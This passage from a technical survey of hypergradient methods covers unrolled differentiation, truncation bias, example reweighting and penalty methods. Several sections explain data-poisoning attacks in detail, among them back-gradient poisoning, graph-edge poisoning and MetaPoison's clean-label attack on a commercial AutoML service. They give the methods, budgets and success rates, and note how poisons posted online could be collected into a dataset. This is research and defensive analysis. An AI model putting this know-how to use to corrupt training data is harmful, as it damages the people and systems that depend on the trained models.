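At every point in training, a holds the rates at which the final outer loss would change if the state there were changed slightly and training continued. Franceschi and colleagues note that the calculation has the same structure as backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same layers repeatedly.

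Three steps of gradient descent on the two-point example illustrate the recurrence. The slope of the training loss is 3θ − 4, so with η = 0.1 each step replaces θ with 0.7θ + 0.4. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.4, then 0.68, then 0.876, where ∇F = −1.124. Each step backward multiplies a by 0.7. The last three columns give each step's contribution to the hypergradient.

| Step | θ before the step | a | Label y₁ | Penalty λ | Learning rate η |
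|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.68 | −1.124 | −0.112 | 0.076 | −2.203 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.787 | −0.079 | 0.031 | −2.203 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.551 | −0.055 | 0 | −2.203 |
| Sum | | | −0.246 | 0.108 | −6.609 |

The entry for the label is close to its value at the optimum, −0.222. The entry for λ is little more than a third of its value at the optimum, because θ stayed small for most of this short run and so the penalty had little effect. The learning rate, whose implicit hypergradient is zero, has the largest entry, because a higher rate would bring the model much closer to 2 in three steps. After 20 steps that entry shrinks to −0.06, because the model has almost converged. The last column gives the hypergradients for a separate learning rate at each of the three steps.

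### Forward mode

Forward-mode differentiation applies the same chain rule in the order of training. It keeps a table Z of the rates at which the current state changes with u, and updates it at each step:

Zₜ = AₜZₜ₋₁ + Bₜ.

Multiplying the final Z by ∇F gives the hypergradient. For the label y₁, Z grows from 0.1 to 0.17 to 0.219, so the hypergradient is 0.219 × −1.124 = −0.246, as before.

Z has one column for every outer variable, and each column takes about as much computation as the training run, which is acceptable for a single learning rate. Forward mode needs no record of earlier steps, and it produces a hypergradient after every step, so an engineer can adjust the rate during training. Franceschi and colleagues suggest using it on endless streams of data, where a backward pass would have no last step to start from.

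Forward mode is too slow for a set of images. Ten MNIST digits have 7,840 pixels, so it would take thousands of times as long as training. The backward recurrence computes the sequence of vectors *a* once and uses it for every outer variable, so it takes only a small multiple of the training time. It therefore suits synthetic images, example weights and poisons.

The backward recurrence takes a lot of memory because it requires storing the state before every step, which training normally overwrites. With 1 GB of parameters and tens of thousands of steps, the stored states would fill tens of terabytes.

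### Running training in reverse

Domke (2012), in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, stored the states, which was practical because his experiments ran at most 15 inner steps. For longer runs he suggested checkpointing, which keeps some states and recomputes the rest. His models cleaned up or labeled an image by minimizing an energy function, and the outer problem adjusted that function to make the results match the correct images. Domke derived backward versions of three optimizers. He fixed the number of steps in advance, because stopping at a convergence threshold can make the result non-differentiable. On a small denoising task, implicit differentiation reached nearly the same training loss in fewer outer steps, but each step took so much computation that it was much slower overall.

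Neural network training involves far more steps. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, who wrote *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided storing the states by recomputing each one from the state that follows it. This works for training with momentum, in which the optimizer keeps a velocity v, a decaying average of past movements. With decay rate γ and gradient g, each step is

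vₜ = γvₜ₋₁ − (1 − γ)g(θₜ₋₁)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηvₜ.

Subtracting ηvₜ from θₜ undoes the step and recovers θₜ₋₁. Computing the gradient there then makes it possible to solve the first line for vₜ₋₁. Plain gradient descent stores no velocity, so finding θₜ₋₁ requires the gradient at θₜ₋₁, the unknown point.

On a real computer, the simple version of this procedure fails completely. The velocity loses its last digits when multiplied by γ, and dividing by γ when reversing the run magnifies the error at every step. Some loss of information is unavoidable because successful training takes many starting points to the same optimum, so the starting point can't be recovered from the optimum alone.

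Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save exactly what the multiplication discards. They store the velocity as a whole number and γ as a fraction. Suppose γ is 9/10 and the velocity is 1,237. Dividing by 10 gives 123 with a remainder of 7, and multiplying 123 by 9 gives 1,107. Any number from 0 to 8 can be added to 1,107 and recovered later, because dividing the sum by 9 still gives 123, with the added number as the remainder. The algorithm adds the 7 and continues with 1,114. To reverse the step, it divides 1,114 by 9, which gives 123 with a remainder of 7, then multiplies 123 by 10 and adds the 7 to restore 1,237. Only information that does not fit in the velocity goes into a separate buffer. With γ = 0.9, the buffer grows by about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, and memory use falls by a factor of about 200.

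### Learned schedules and a learned training set

Maclaurin and colleagues used these hypergradients to learn a separate learning rate for every step and every layer, with different rates for weights and biases. Their network had four layers and trained for 100 steps on 10,000 MNIST images, so there were 800 learning rates to learn. They used a new random start for each outer step so that the schedule would not depend on any one run. The learned schedule began with large steps in the top layer only, later took larger steps in the first layer, and reduced the step size in every layer during the last ten steps. They also tuned the scale of the initial weights in each layer, and the value for the first layer's weights matched a common rule of thumb.

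Maclaurin and colleagues also treated the training images as an outer variable. They started with ten blank images with the fixed labels 0 to 9 and adjusted every pixel to improve performance on 10,000 validation images. They presented the resulting training set as a proof of concept and did not report the accuracy of a model trained on it. Wang and colleagues gave dataset distillation its name three years later.

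### Back-gradient poisoning

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues brought the technique to data poisoning. Earlier attacks used implicit differentiation, which the researchers considered impractical for neural networks because training must reach an optimum with high precision. Unrolling let them stop the surrogate's training after 60 to 200 steps in most of their experiments.

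The attack otherwise works like the one Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines. The attacker starts with a mislabeled copy of a real example and repeatedly changes it along the hypergradient to increase the validation loss. If there are several poisons, the attacker optimizes one at a time and holds the others fixed.

Muñoz-González and colleagues credit the idea of reversing training to Domke and to Maclaurin and colleagues, although Domke stored the training states. Their algorithm reverses plain gradient descent only approximately, because it estimates each earlier state using the gradient at the later one. In the two-point example with η = 0.1, the distance from the optimum should grow by a factor of 1.43 with each step backward, but this rule gives 1.3. After ten steps backward, the recovered distance is 39% of the true one. A smaller learning rate reduces the error.

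The table lists their main attacks. The spam data record which of 54 words each email contains, and the small network has ten hidden units.

| Victim | Task | Training examples | Poisons | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear classifiers | Spam | 100 | Up to 20 | Error rises to as much as 30% |
| Small neural network | Spam | 100 | Up to 20 | Error rises to as much as 25% |
| Logistic regression | Ten MNIST digits | 1,000 | Up to 60 | Error almost doubles |
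| Logistic regression | Making 8s look like 3s | 1,000 | Up to 40 | Error on 8s rises from about 20% to 50% |
| Logistic regression | Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 1,000 | 10 | Error rises from 2% to 4.3% |
| Convolutional network | Digits 1, 5 and 6 | 1,000 | 10 | No significant increase |

The optimization clearly helped against logistic regression. On the three-digit task, ten randomly mislabeled images raised the error only to 2.1%. Poisons transferred well between the two linear classifiers and did some damage to the small neural network. Poisons optimized against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers.

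The last row matters most for modern systems. Muñoz-González and colleagues cautiously interpret it as a sign that deep networks may resist small amounts of poison, but a weak attack would explain it equally well. The poisons for the convolutional network were visually indistinguishable from the original digits, so the optimization may hardly have changed them. A better hypergradient might have done more damage, as KFAC later did in the TGDA attack.

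### Poisoned graphs

In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used unrolling to poison the connections between examples. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph convolutional network (GCN) can predict each paper's topic from its attributes and those of its neighbors. The attacker adds or removes edges before training so that the network makes more mistakes.

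Zügner and Günnemann represent the graph as a table with a 1 for every connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. They treat the entries as continuous numbers and compute the hypergradient through 100 steps of momentum training. Cora-ML, one of their citation graphs, has 2,810 nodes and therefore nearly four million pairs, far too many for forward mode.

An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot make small changes to it. The attack uses the hypergradient to score every possible change, makes the highest-scoring one allowed, retrains the surrogate from a new random start and repeats. A change must not disconnect any node and must keep the distribution of edges per node almost unchanged. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML takes about 400 rounds.

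The attacker sees the whole graph and the labels of 10% of the nodes but does not know the victim's model, so the attack uses a surrogate, a GCN simplified by removing the nonlinear function between its layers. The attacker wants to raise the error on the other 90% of nodes. Their labels are unknown, so the surrogate first predicts them, and the attack maximizes the loss measured against those predicted labels.

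The next table gives the GCN's error rate after each method has changed 5% of the edges. PolBlogs is a graph of links between political blogs. The random method uses all the true labels to connect nodes of different classes and disconnect nodes of the same class. The "parameters fixed" method takes the gradient of the attacker's loss after training but ignores how the graph affects the trained parameters.

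| Graph | Clean | Random changes | Parameters fixed | Summed gradients | Unrolled hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 22.5% |

Ignoring the effect on training made the gradient almost useless, so the benefit of unrolling is unusually clear here. The "summed gradients" method is a compromise that computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the graph at every training step, with the parameters fixed, and adds up the results. It needs no stored states or second derivatives, and it did between a third and two thirds as much damage as the full method.

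In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann confirmed that the attack works through training. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A network trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. A network trained on the poisoned graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even when they tested it on the clean graph.

The damage did not always transfer. DeepWalk learns a description of each node from random walks, without labels, and a simple classifier then uses those descriptions. On PolBlogs, the attack raised the classifier's error from 5.3% to 59.0%, but it had no effect on Citeseer. Attackers who saw only 30% of the nodes and made 10% changes raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.2% but barely affected it on Citeseer. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies the same approach,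 unrolled hypergradients, to models that predict missing edges.

### Distilled images

Wang and colleagues unroll training on the synthetic images alone. Their algorithm samples several starting networks and takes one gradient step from each on the synthetic images. It then measures the loss on a batch of real images and uses the hypergradient to update the pixels and the learning rate by gradient descent. The longer version has ten steps, each with its own learning rate and its own images, one per class, and the network goes through the sequence three times. For the backward pass, they use back-gradient optimization, citing Domke and Maclaurin and colleagues.

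With the same number of images, several steps gave much higher accuracy than one. Their analysis of linear regression helps to explain why. After one step, the parameters equal (I − ηH)θ₀ plus a term that does not depend on the starting point θ₀. For the images to work from every starting point, I − ηH must be zero, so the synthetic data must produce equal curvature in every direction. That takes at least as many synthetic examples as input features. In the two-point example, which has only one parameter, one step with a learning rate of 1/3 reaches 4/3 from any starting point.

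Simple alternatives were sometimes competitive. On MNIST with random starting networks, training on averages of real images gave 77.1% accuracy, close to the 79.5% from distilled images. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar stored example, reached 92.2% using 100 cluster centers. Distillation had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10, where it beat the best alternative by more than seven points.

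The images were most effective when the starting network was known and already trained on another task. Wang and colleagues used one distilled image per category to adapt a pretrained AlexNet to PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. The network reached 70.75%, compared with 75.57% after fine-tuning on the full dataset and 19.41% with randomly chosen real images. An attacker who knows which public model a victim will fine-tune would have the same advantage.

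The poisoning attack by Wang and colleagues makes a trained classifier mistake one category for another. It uses the one-step version of this algorithm with altered labels in the outer loss. Each round starts from a sample of well-trained networks, so the attacker does not need the victim's exact parameters. On CIFAR-10, the attack caused the classifier to mistake more of the attacked category for the target than falsely labeled real images did, but accuracy on the altered labels as a whole was only slightly higher.

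This attack gives the attacker more control than ordinary poisoning does. The attacker supplies every image in the batch for that step and also chooses the learning rate. Wang and colleagues imagine someone hijacking a data feed for a single update of a system that keeps learning. The experiment ends after that update, so it doesn't show whether further training on clean data would repair the damage.

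### Exploding and chaotic hypergradients

The backward recurrence multiplies a by one matrix Aₜ per step, so the size of a over a long run depends on whether these matrices shrink or stretch it. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (2020) analyzes unrolling assuming that every training step is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A suitable learning rate guarantees this if the loss curves upward in every direction. The influence of early steps then fades, though sometimes slowly. If the steepest curvature is 1,000 times the flattest, the guaranteed factor is 0.998, and a small change to the state can keep up to 14% of its size after 1,000 steps.

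This is not guaranteed for neural network losses. In a direction of negative curvature, or when the learning rate is too high for the curvature, a step can move nearby states apart. If each step multiplies the distance between them by 1.1, that distance grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps.

A loss with one parameter shows how this can happen even when training stays within bounds. With the loss ¼θ⁴ − θ² and a learning rate of 1, each step replaces θ with 3θ − θ³. If θ = 2 sin φ, the step triples the angle φ. The parameter therefore stays between −2 and 2, but a tiny difference between two starting angles triples at every step. After 20 steps, the derivative of the final value with respect to the starting value is typically in the billions, although the final value can't change by more than 4. The derivative is correct, but the slope reverses within about a billionth of a unit,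 so following the derivative is no better than guessing. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the same loss converges to a minimum and the derivative shrinks toward zero.

Mathematicians call such extreme sensitivity chaos. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a common cause of failure when researchers differentiate through repeated calculations. Its examples include recurrent networks, physics simulations and learned optimizers, which are networks trained to train other networks. Maclaurin and colleagues had already seen the problem when they trained a network with two hidden layers for 50 steps at different learning rates. At high rates, the hypergradient no longer indicated which way the loss was heading.

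More memory does not help with this, because the problem is the exact hypergradient itself. One alternative is to average over random disturbances. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) does this for a chaotic network of 50 layers with nine units each, without sending gradients backward. The method must assume noise at each layer, which can bias the result if the original network has none.

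Growing hypergradients limit how widely hyperparameter tuning can search. Maclaurin and colleagues began with small learning rates and stopped the outer optimization when the hypergradient started to grow, so they avoided the more aggressive settings. Data reweighting avoided the problem in the original hypercleaning experiment because Franceschi and colleagues used a linear classifier, whose loss has no negative curvature. In a deep network, the hypergradient for an example's weight could depend more on chance details of one training run than on the quality of the label.

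Distillation needs enough steps for the network to learn from the images, but each added step lengthens the product of matrices. The runs in Wang and colleagues' main experiments lasted only 30 steps.

Chaotic training would hurt attackers most, because they need a hypergradient that remains valid for a run they do not control. If training is chaotic, the hypergradient describes only the surrogate's run, with its particular starting point and order of examples. The results so far are consistent with this, although no experiment isolates chaos as the cause. Attacks that unrolled many steps did clear damage when the surrogate was linear or very small, as with logistic regression and the simplified GCN, but the attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues on a convolutional network had almost no effect. The malicious images made by Wang and colleagues did work on convolutional networks, but that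 attack unrolls only a single step. An attacker can truncate the unrolling to limit the growth, but the hypergradient then ignores what the poisons do early in training.

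## Short look-ahead and penalty methods

Truncated unrolling trains the model for the usual number of steps but runs the backward recurrence through only the last K of them. This saves memory and limits the gradient's chaotic growth, but the hypergradient omits the outer variable's effects on earlier steps.

### How much truncation loses

In the two-point example at its trained optimum, again with a learning rate of 0.1, each backward step multiplies a by 0.7. For the label y₁, the last training step contributes 0.1 × (−2/3) = −0.067 to the hypergradient, the step before it −0.047, and the one before that −0.033. The whole series sums to the implicit value, −0.222, and the first K terms sum to a fraction 1 − 0.7ᴷ of it.

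In a direction with curvature h, K steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − 0.1h)ᴷ of the true value. A larger outer step makes up for the shortfall when there is only one parameter, but with several parameters the fraction varies with the curvature of each direction.

| Steps K | Recovered at curvature 3 | Recovered at curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 1% |
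| 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

These are the partial sums of the Neumann series, with the learning rate as the step size α. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* proved the equivalence a year before Lorraine and colleagues did.

Neglecting flat directions can even reverse the sign of a hypergradient. Suppose a model has one direction with curvature 3 and another with curvature 0.01. The product of a training example's gradient and the outer gradient is 3 in the steep direction, where the example helps, and −0.1 in the flat one, where it hurts. The influence function divides each product by its curvature and changes the sign, which gives −1 + 10 = 9. The example hurts more than it helps, so its weight should fall. Ten steps of unrolling with step size 0.1 give −0.97 + 0.10 = −0.87, and an algorithm that uses this value raises the weight. Unrolling gives the correct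 sign only with 106 or more steps.

*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* proves that the error shrinks exponentially with K if the training loss curves upward in every direction near the end of training. The flattest direction sets the rate, and at a curvature of 0.01 the error bound shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The paper also gives conditions under which even K = 1 leads to a point where the true hypergradient is zero. One condition is that the outer variable can push the parameters in every direction. A single example weight can't do that, and neither can the weights in hypercleaning, because the classifier has more parameters than there are weights. In the paper's hypercleaning test, the truncated runs settled at points where the true hypergradient was not zero.

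Truncation still lowered test accuracy only slightly. Each outer step in that test involved 100 training steps. Differentiating through only the last one gave 87.50% test accuracy, the last five gave 88.05%, and all 100 gave 88.33%. Using the last five steps identified the corrupted labels as well as the full hypergradient did, in about half the time.

Another of the paper's experiments tuned a network to recognize handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. Tuning with ten-step hypergradients reached 97.8% accuracy after 15,000 outer steps, while full unrolling reached 95.8% after 5,000 and took slightly longer in total. With a fixed computing budget, many approximate hypergradients can therefore give better accuracy than fewer exact ones. The truncation error here fell exponentially with K only when the training loss included regularization. Without it, the loss presumably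 had directions too flat for the theorem to apply.

### Short-horizon bias

Some methods also shorten the training run itself. They train for a few steps, score the resulting model and differentiate through all of those steps. The hypergradient is exact for the short run, but the score may favor settings that do badly over a full run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) show in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this problem can be severe for learning rates.

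Ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the parameters jitter, and the jitter raises the loss most in steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter, which lowers the loss at once. It also slows progress along flat directions, but the effect of this on the loss appears only much later. Tuning the learning rate with a short look-ahead therefore gives values that are too low.

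Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a short look-ahead on a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters. A schedule of learning rates and momentum optimized for the loss after 250 steps reached a loss of 4.25. A greedy schedule, which at every step minimized the loss one step ahead, ended at 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best constant settings. They then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network trained on MNIST. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left the training loss more than a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for all 20,000.

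The bias requires both noise and unequal curvature. On a quadratic loss without noise, the greedy schedule is optimal. The truncation error in the noiseless two-point example is therefore a separate effect, although flat directions are neglected in both cases. Removing noise only from the look-ahead does not help. When Wu and colleagues used the same batch for every look-ahead step, the tuned learning rates became so high that training became unstable.

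Example weights can cause the same problem indirectly. Doubling every weight in a batch has the same effect on a plain gradient step as doubling the learning rate, so a short look-ahead could shrink all the weights together. A one-step look-ahead method has to prevent this.

### Reweighting one step ahead

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, compute new example weights at every training step:

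1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of clean validation examples.
2. Put a weight of zero on each training example and take a trial gradient step. The step goes nowhere, but the rate at which its result would change with each weight is well defined.
3. Compute the hypergradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights.
4. Set each weight to minus its hypergradient, or to zero if that is negative, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
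5. Take the real training step with these weights.

The hypergradient in step 3 is −α∇ℓᵢᵀ∇F, where α is the learning rate. This is the influence function with the inverse Hessian replaced by a constant. The algorithm gives weight to an example if its gradient points the same way as the validation gradient, and ignores it if the two conflict. The rescaling in step 4 stops the weights from changing the effective learning rate, and Ren and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues as one reason for it.

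In the two-point example at θ = 4/3, the validation slope is −2/3 and the two training points have slopes of 1/3 and −5/3. The first point's slope has the opposite sign to the validation slope, so that point gets a weight of 0 and the second gets all the weight. Training then settles at θ = 3/2, the same model that cutting w₁ to zero produced earlier. Without regularization, θ would climb past 2, the weight would jump to the first point, and θ would hover around 2 while the weights kept switching. The method can thus produce a good model without settling on reusable weights.

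The extra passes roughly triple the training time. Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR images after giving 40% of the training images random wrong labels, with 1,000 clean images for validation. "Fine-tuned" means the network trained further on the clean images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.64% | 9.94% |
| Ordinary training | 67.97% | 50.66% |
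| Ordinary training, fine-tuned | 78.66% | 54.52% |
| Random weights, fine-tuned | 86.55% | 58.54% |
| One-step look-ahead | 86.92% | 61.34% |

On CIFAR-10, weights drawn at random for each batch did almost as well as learned ones, without any hypergradient. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regularizer. The look-ahead had a clearer advantage when the wrong labels were all the same class, as happens when annotators overlook objects and mark them as background. In that setting, with ten clean images per class, it reached 86.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.98% for the best fine-tuned alternative and 69.51% for random weights, which used no clean images.

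The clean set can be very small. On CIFAR-10, cutting it to 15 images in total lowered accuracy by only about two points, whereas fine-tuning needed around 1,000 images to reach comparable accuracy. Ren and colleagues conclude that the clean images act more as a regularizer than as training data.

Meta-Weight-Net, which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the separate weights with a small network that takes an example's training loss and returns its weight. The solver updates this network with the same one-step look-ahead. If examples with a high loss tend to conflict with the validation gradient, the network learns to give a high loss a low weight. That suits noisy labels, because mislabeled examples usually have a high loss. For a dataset with rare classes, the network can learn the opposite rule, because the rare examples have a high loss. Ren and colleagues had pointed out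 that anyone using a fixed rule based on the loss must choose between these two assumptions. A weighting network also keeps what it learned from one batch to the next, and it doesn't grow with the dataset.

SAMA, the method by Choe and colleagues that replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, also amounts to one-step unrolling, as Liao and colleagues point out. The implicit formula still contains the mixed second derivatives M, but SAMA avoids computing them explicitly. It shifts the parameters a tiny distance in each direction along ∇F and compares the gradients with respect to the outer variable at the two points, which takes two ordinary gradient computations. SAMA also accounts for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's gradient before taking a step. The result is still a one-step hypergradient, with the bias shown in the first row of the curvature table.

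### MetaPoison

Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled up to 200 steps on one surrogate, and their poisons had almost no effect on a convolutional network. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) unrolled two steps on each of 24 surrogates and poisoned much deeper networks, although its goal was narrower. The attacker picks a single image, such as a photograph of a particular bird, and tries to make the victim's network classify it as a dog. To do this, the attacker slightly alters some of the dog pictures in the training set and leaves their labels correct. The bird photograph is not altered and is not in the training set.

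Huang and colleagues found that poisons crafted on one surrogate fit that network's weights at that moment and failed on newly initialized networks. They therefore averaged over many possible training runs:

1. Train 24 surrogates for different lengths of time, from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to 24.
2. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that include the current poisons.
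3. Measure the attacker's loss on the target image for every copy and average the results.
4. Send this average back through the two steps to the pixels of the poisons, update them, and move them back within the permitted limits. A pixel may change by at most 8 levels out of 255, and the image's colors may also shift slightly.
5. Give each original surrogate one more ordinary epoch. Restart any surrogate that has finished its schedule from new random weights.

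Sixty rounds of this take about six hours on one graphics processor for 500 poisons.

Two training steps are far too few to change the target's label. In one experiment, the average loss over the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4, but the label would have changed only if the loss had fallen below zero. A victim, however, trains on the poisons for 200 epochs, and small changes in the same direction add up. The surrogates' loss stopped improving after about 25 rounds, while the effect on fully trained victims kept growing for up to 200 rounds. A short look-ahead can therefore find a useful direction even when its loss predicts the final result poorly.

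Looking one step ahead gave weaker poisons. Results varied little between two and nine steps and were slightly better at twelve. Huang and colleagues justify the short look-ahead partly with the exponential error bound for truncated unrolling. That bound holds only if the loss curves upward in every direction, and a half-trained network may not have such a loss. Their test also doesn't measure how much a far longer, still stable look-ahead would add, because at a curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, even twelve steps recover only about 1% of the true hypergradient. Their second argument, that exact hypergradients for one run overfit that run, fits the experiments better. The attack was ineffective with a single surrogate, and success rose with the number of surrogates until it leveled off around 24.

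The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images. An attack succeeds if the victim model assigns the attacker's chosen label to the target, except in the self-concealment test, where any wrong label counts.

| Victim or goal | Poison budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a network the attacker knows | 0.05% (25 images) | 100% |
| Training from scratch, three architectures | 1% (500 images) | 40–90% |
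| Google Cloud AutoML | 0.5% (250 images) | Over 15% |
| Self-concealment: poisons from the target's own class | 10% | 95–100% |
| Poisons spread over all ten classes | 10% | 40–50% |

Earlier clean-label attacks worked only against victims who fine-tuned a pretrained network. They made a poison resemble the target in that network's internal features, which a victim who trains from scratch never has. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this feature-collision approach had a 0% success rate against training from scratch at every budget. MetaPoison sometimes succeeded with a single altered image.

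The attack also tolerated differences between the surrogates and the victim. Poisons crafted on ResNet20, a 20-layer network, worked on two other architectures more than 70% of the time, but those crafted on VGG13, an older design, did much worse on ResNet20. Changing the learning rate or batch size reduced success somewhat, as did randomly cropping and flipping the training images.

Google Cloud AutoML was a stricter test because the service hides its architecture and training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded the poisoned dataset, let the service train a classifier, and submitted the image of the target bird. The result shows that poisons can carry over to a commercial system the attacker cannot inspect. The success rate is imprecise because it comes from 20 trained models.

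A poisoning attack can work even if only some of the poisons reach the training set. When Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisons and used a random 500 of them, the attack worked better than with 500 poisons crafted together. This would help an attacker who posts images online and waits for a dataset builder to collect some of them.

MetaPoison's default victim networks were easier targets than a carefully trained network. They trained without random crops or weight decay, and the ResNet20 models reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images, compared with 92.5% for the similar 32-layer network that Ren and colleagues used. Success also depended heavily on which image the attacker chose as the target. When Huang and colleagues tried availability poisoning, which aims to lower accuracy on all images, the error rose by only a few percentage points. MetaPoison thus disproves the idea that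 deep networks resist small amounts of poison, but only for targeted attacks.

In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that training many surrogates takes a lot of time and memory and still can't cover every way a victim might train. They use one trained model and shift its parameters a small distance in the direction that most weakens the attack. They then optimize the poisons against this shifted model, so that the attack should also work on models with similar parameters. Finding the shift takes one extra gradient. The method searches only nearby parameters of the same architecture, so it can't directly represent other architectures, although He and colleagues report that it helps against them too. They combine it with gradient matching, the successor to MetaPoison that doesn't use unrolling.

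### Carrying the model over

After each change to the outer variable, a solver can retrain the model from scratch (a cold start) or continue from the current one (a warm start). Warm starts save so much computation that most large-scale methods use them, including those of Lorraine and colleagues and Ren and colleagues. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol and colleagues (2022) analyze how this choice affects the solution when many models fit the training data equally well.

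A small distillation problem shows the risk. A model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the outer loss is lowest when both parameters equal 1. The model starts at (0, 0), and the distiller has one synthetic point, initially at x = (1, 0) with the label 1. Training moves the model to (1, 0). The distiller then moves the point to x = (0, 1) and keeps the label. With a warm start, training changes only the second parameter, and the model reaches (1, 1). The outer loss is now at its minimum, so the hypergradient is zero and the search ends.

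A new model trained on the final point ends at (0, 1). The warm-started model had learned from both positions of the point, but only the second is published. The point x = (1, 1) with the label 2 would be better, because training a new model on it gives (1, 1), but nothing in the warm-started search moves the point there.

This need not be a problem for an engineer who tunes hyperparameters and keeps the resulting model. But distilled or poisoned data must work when somebody else trains a newly initialized model on it. MetaPoison restarts its surrogate models for this reason. The success rate over 100 victims was 60% when Huang and colleagues restarted from new weights, and 51% when they kept the original starting weights throughout.

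### Penalizing the gap

A penalty method treats the parameters and the outer variable as two sets of unknowns and adjusts them together. Let V(u) be the lowest training loss that any parameters can reach under the setup u. This is the value function. The gap

q(θ, u) = L(θ, u) − V(u)

is never negative, and it is zero exactly when θ minimizes the training loss. The bilevel problem is therefore the same as minimizing F(θ) subject to q(θ, u) = 0. A penalty method replaces the constraint with a cost:

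minimize F(θ) + ρ q(θ, u) over both θ and u,

where a larger ρ enforces the constraint more strictly.

V(u) depends on the trained model θ*(u), so its gradient might seem to require the same hard derivative as before. It doesn't, because the slope of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero at θ*. A small movement of θ* leaves the loss unchanged to first order, and the gradient of V is simply ∂L/∂u with the parameters held at θ*. The gradient of the whole penalized objective with respect to u is then

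ρ [∂L/∂u at θ − ∂L/∂u at θ*].

It contains first derivatives only. When F also depends directly on u, its own derivative joins the sum.

In the two-point example with λ = 1, the gap is (3/2)(θ − 4/3)². For a fixed λ, the penalized objective is lowest at θ = (2 + 4ρ)/(1 + 3ρ), which lies between the trained value of 4/3 and the desired value of 2. The derivative of L with respect to λ is θ²/2, so the formula needs only the two values of θ. The true hypergradient for λ is 8/27, or about 0.2963.

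| Penalty ρ | Penalized θ | Estimated hypergradient for λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5000 | 0.2361 |
| 10 | 1.3548 | 0.2891 |
| 100 | 1.3355 | 0.2956 |

The penalty method still involves the inverse Hessian. For large ρ, the difference between the two models is close to −H⁻¹∇F/ρ, so training the second model approximately solves the linear system from implicit differentiation. If this training uses gradient descent, progress is still slow along flat directions, and stopping early produces much the same bias as truncated unrolling.

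A small ρ gives a biased hypergradient, as the first row shows. But with a large ρ, the two models become almost identical, and the formula multiplies their tiny difference, along with any noise from random batches, by a large number.

### BOME

Liu and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a practical algorithm called BOME. Each outer step has three parts:

1. Starting from the current parameters θ, take a few gradient steps on the training loss. The result, θ̃, stands in for the true optimum.
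2. Estimate the gap as L(θ, u) − L(θ̃, u), and compute its gradient with respect to θ and u while holding θ̃ fixed.
3. Move θ and u together against ∇F + ρ∇q.

BOME chooses ρ anew each time. It takes the smallest value, never below zero, that makes the step shrink the gap at a preset rate:

ρ = max(0, c − ∇F·∇q / ‖∇q‖²),

where c sets the rate and both gradients cover θ and u. If lowering the outer loss already closes the gap fast enough, ρ is zero. If the two goals conflict, ρ grows until the step closes the gap fast enough.

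Suppose the two-point model is at θ = 1.5 with λ = 1, the optimum of 4/3 is known, and c = 0.5. The outer objective pulls θ up toward 2, and the training loss pulls it down. The formula gives ρ = 1.32. With an outer step size of 0.1, θ falls to 1.484 and λ falls to 0.969. The lower λ raises the trained optimum to 1.347, so θ's distance from it shrinks from 0.167 to 0.137. Over many steps, the optimum rises and θ stays close to it.

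BOME always warm-starts, because θ carries over from one step to the next. It also needs a good estimate of the lowest training loss. If θ̃ is far from the optimum, the estimated gap is too small, and the algorithm can accept parameters that ordinary training would never produce.

### Language-model data and learned world models

The penalty formula becomes especially simple for data reweighting. When u is a list of weights, the derivative of the training loss with respect to wᵢ is ℓᵢ, the loss on source i. The hypergradient for that source is then

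ρ [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ*)].

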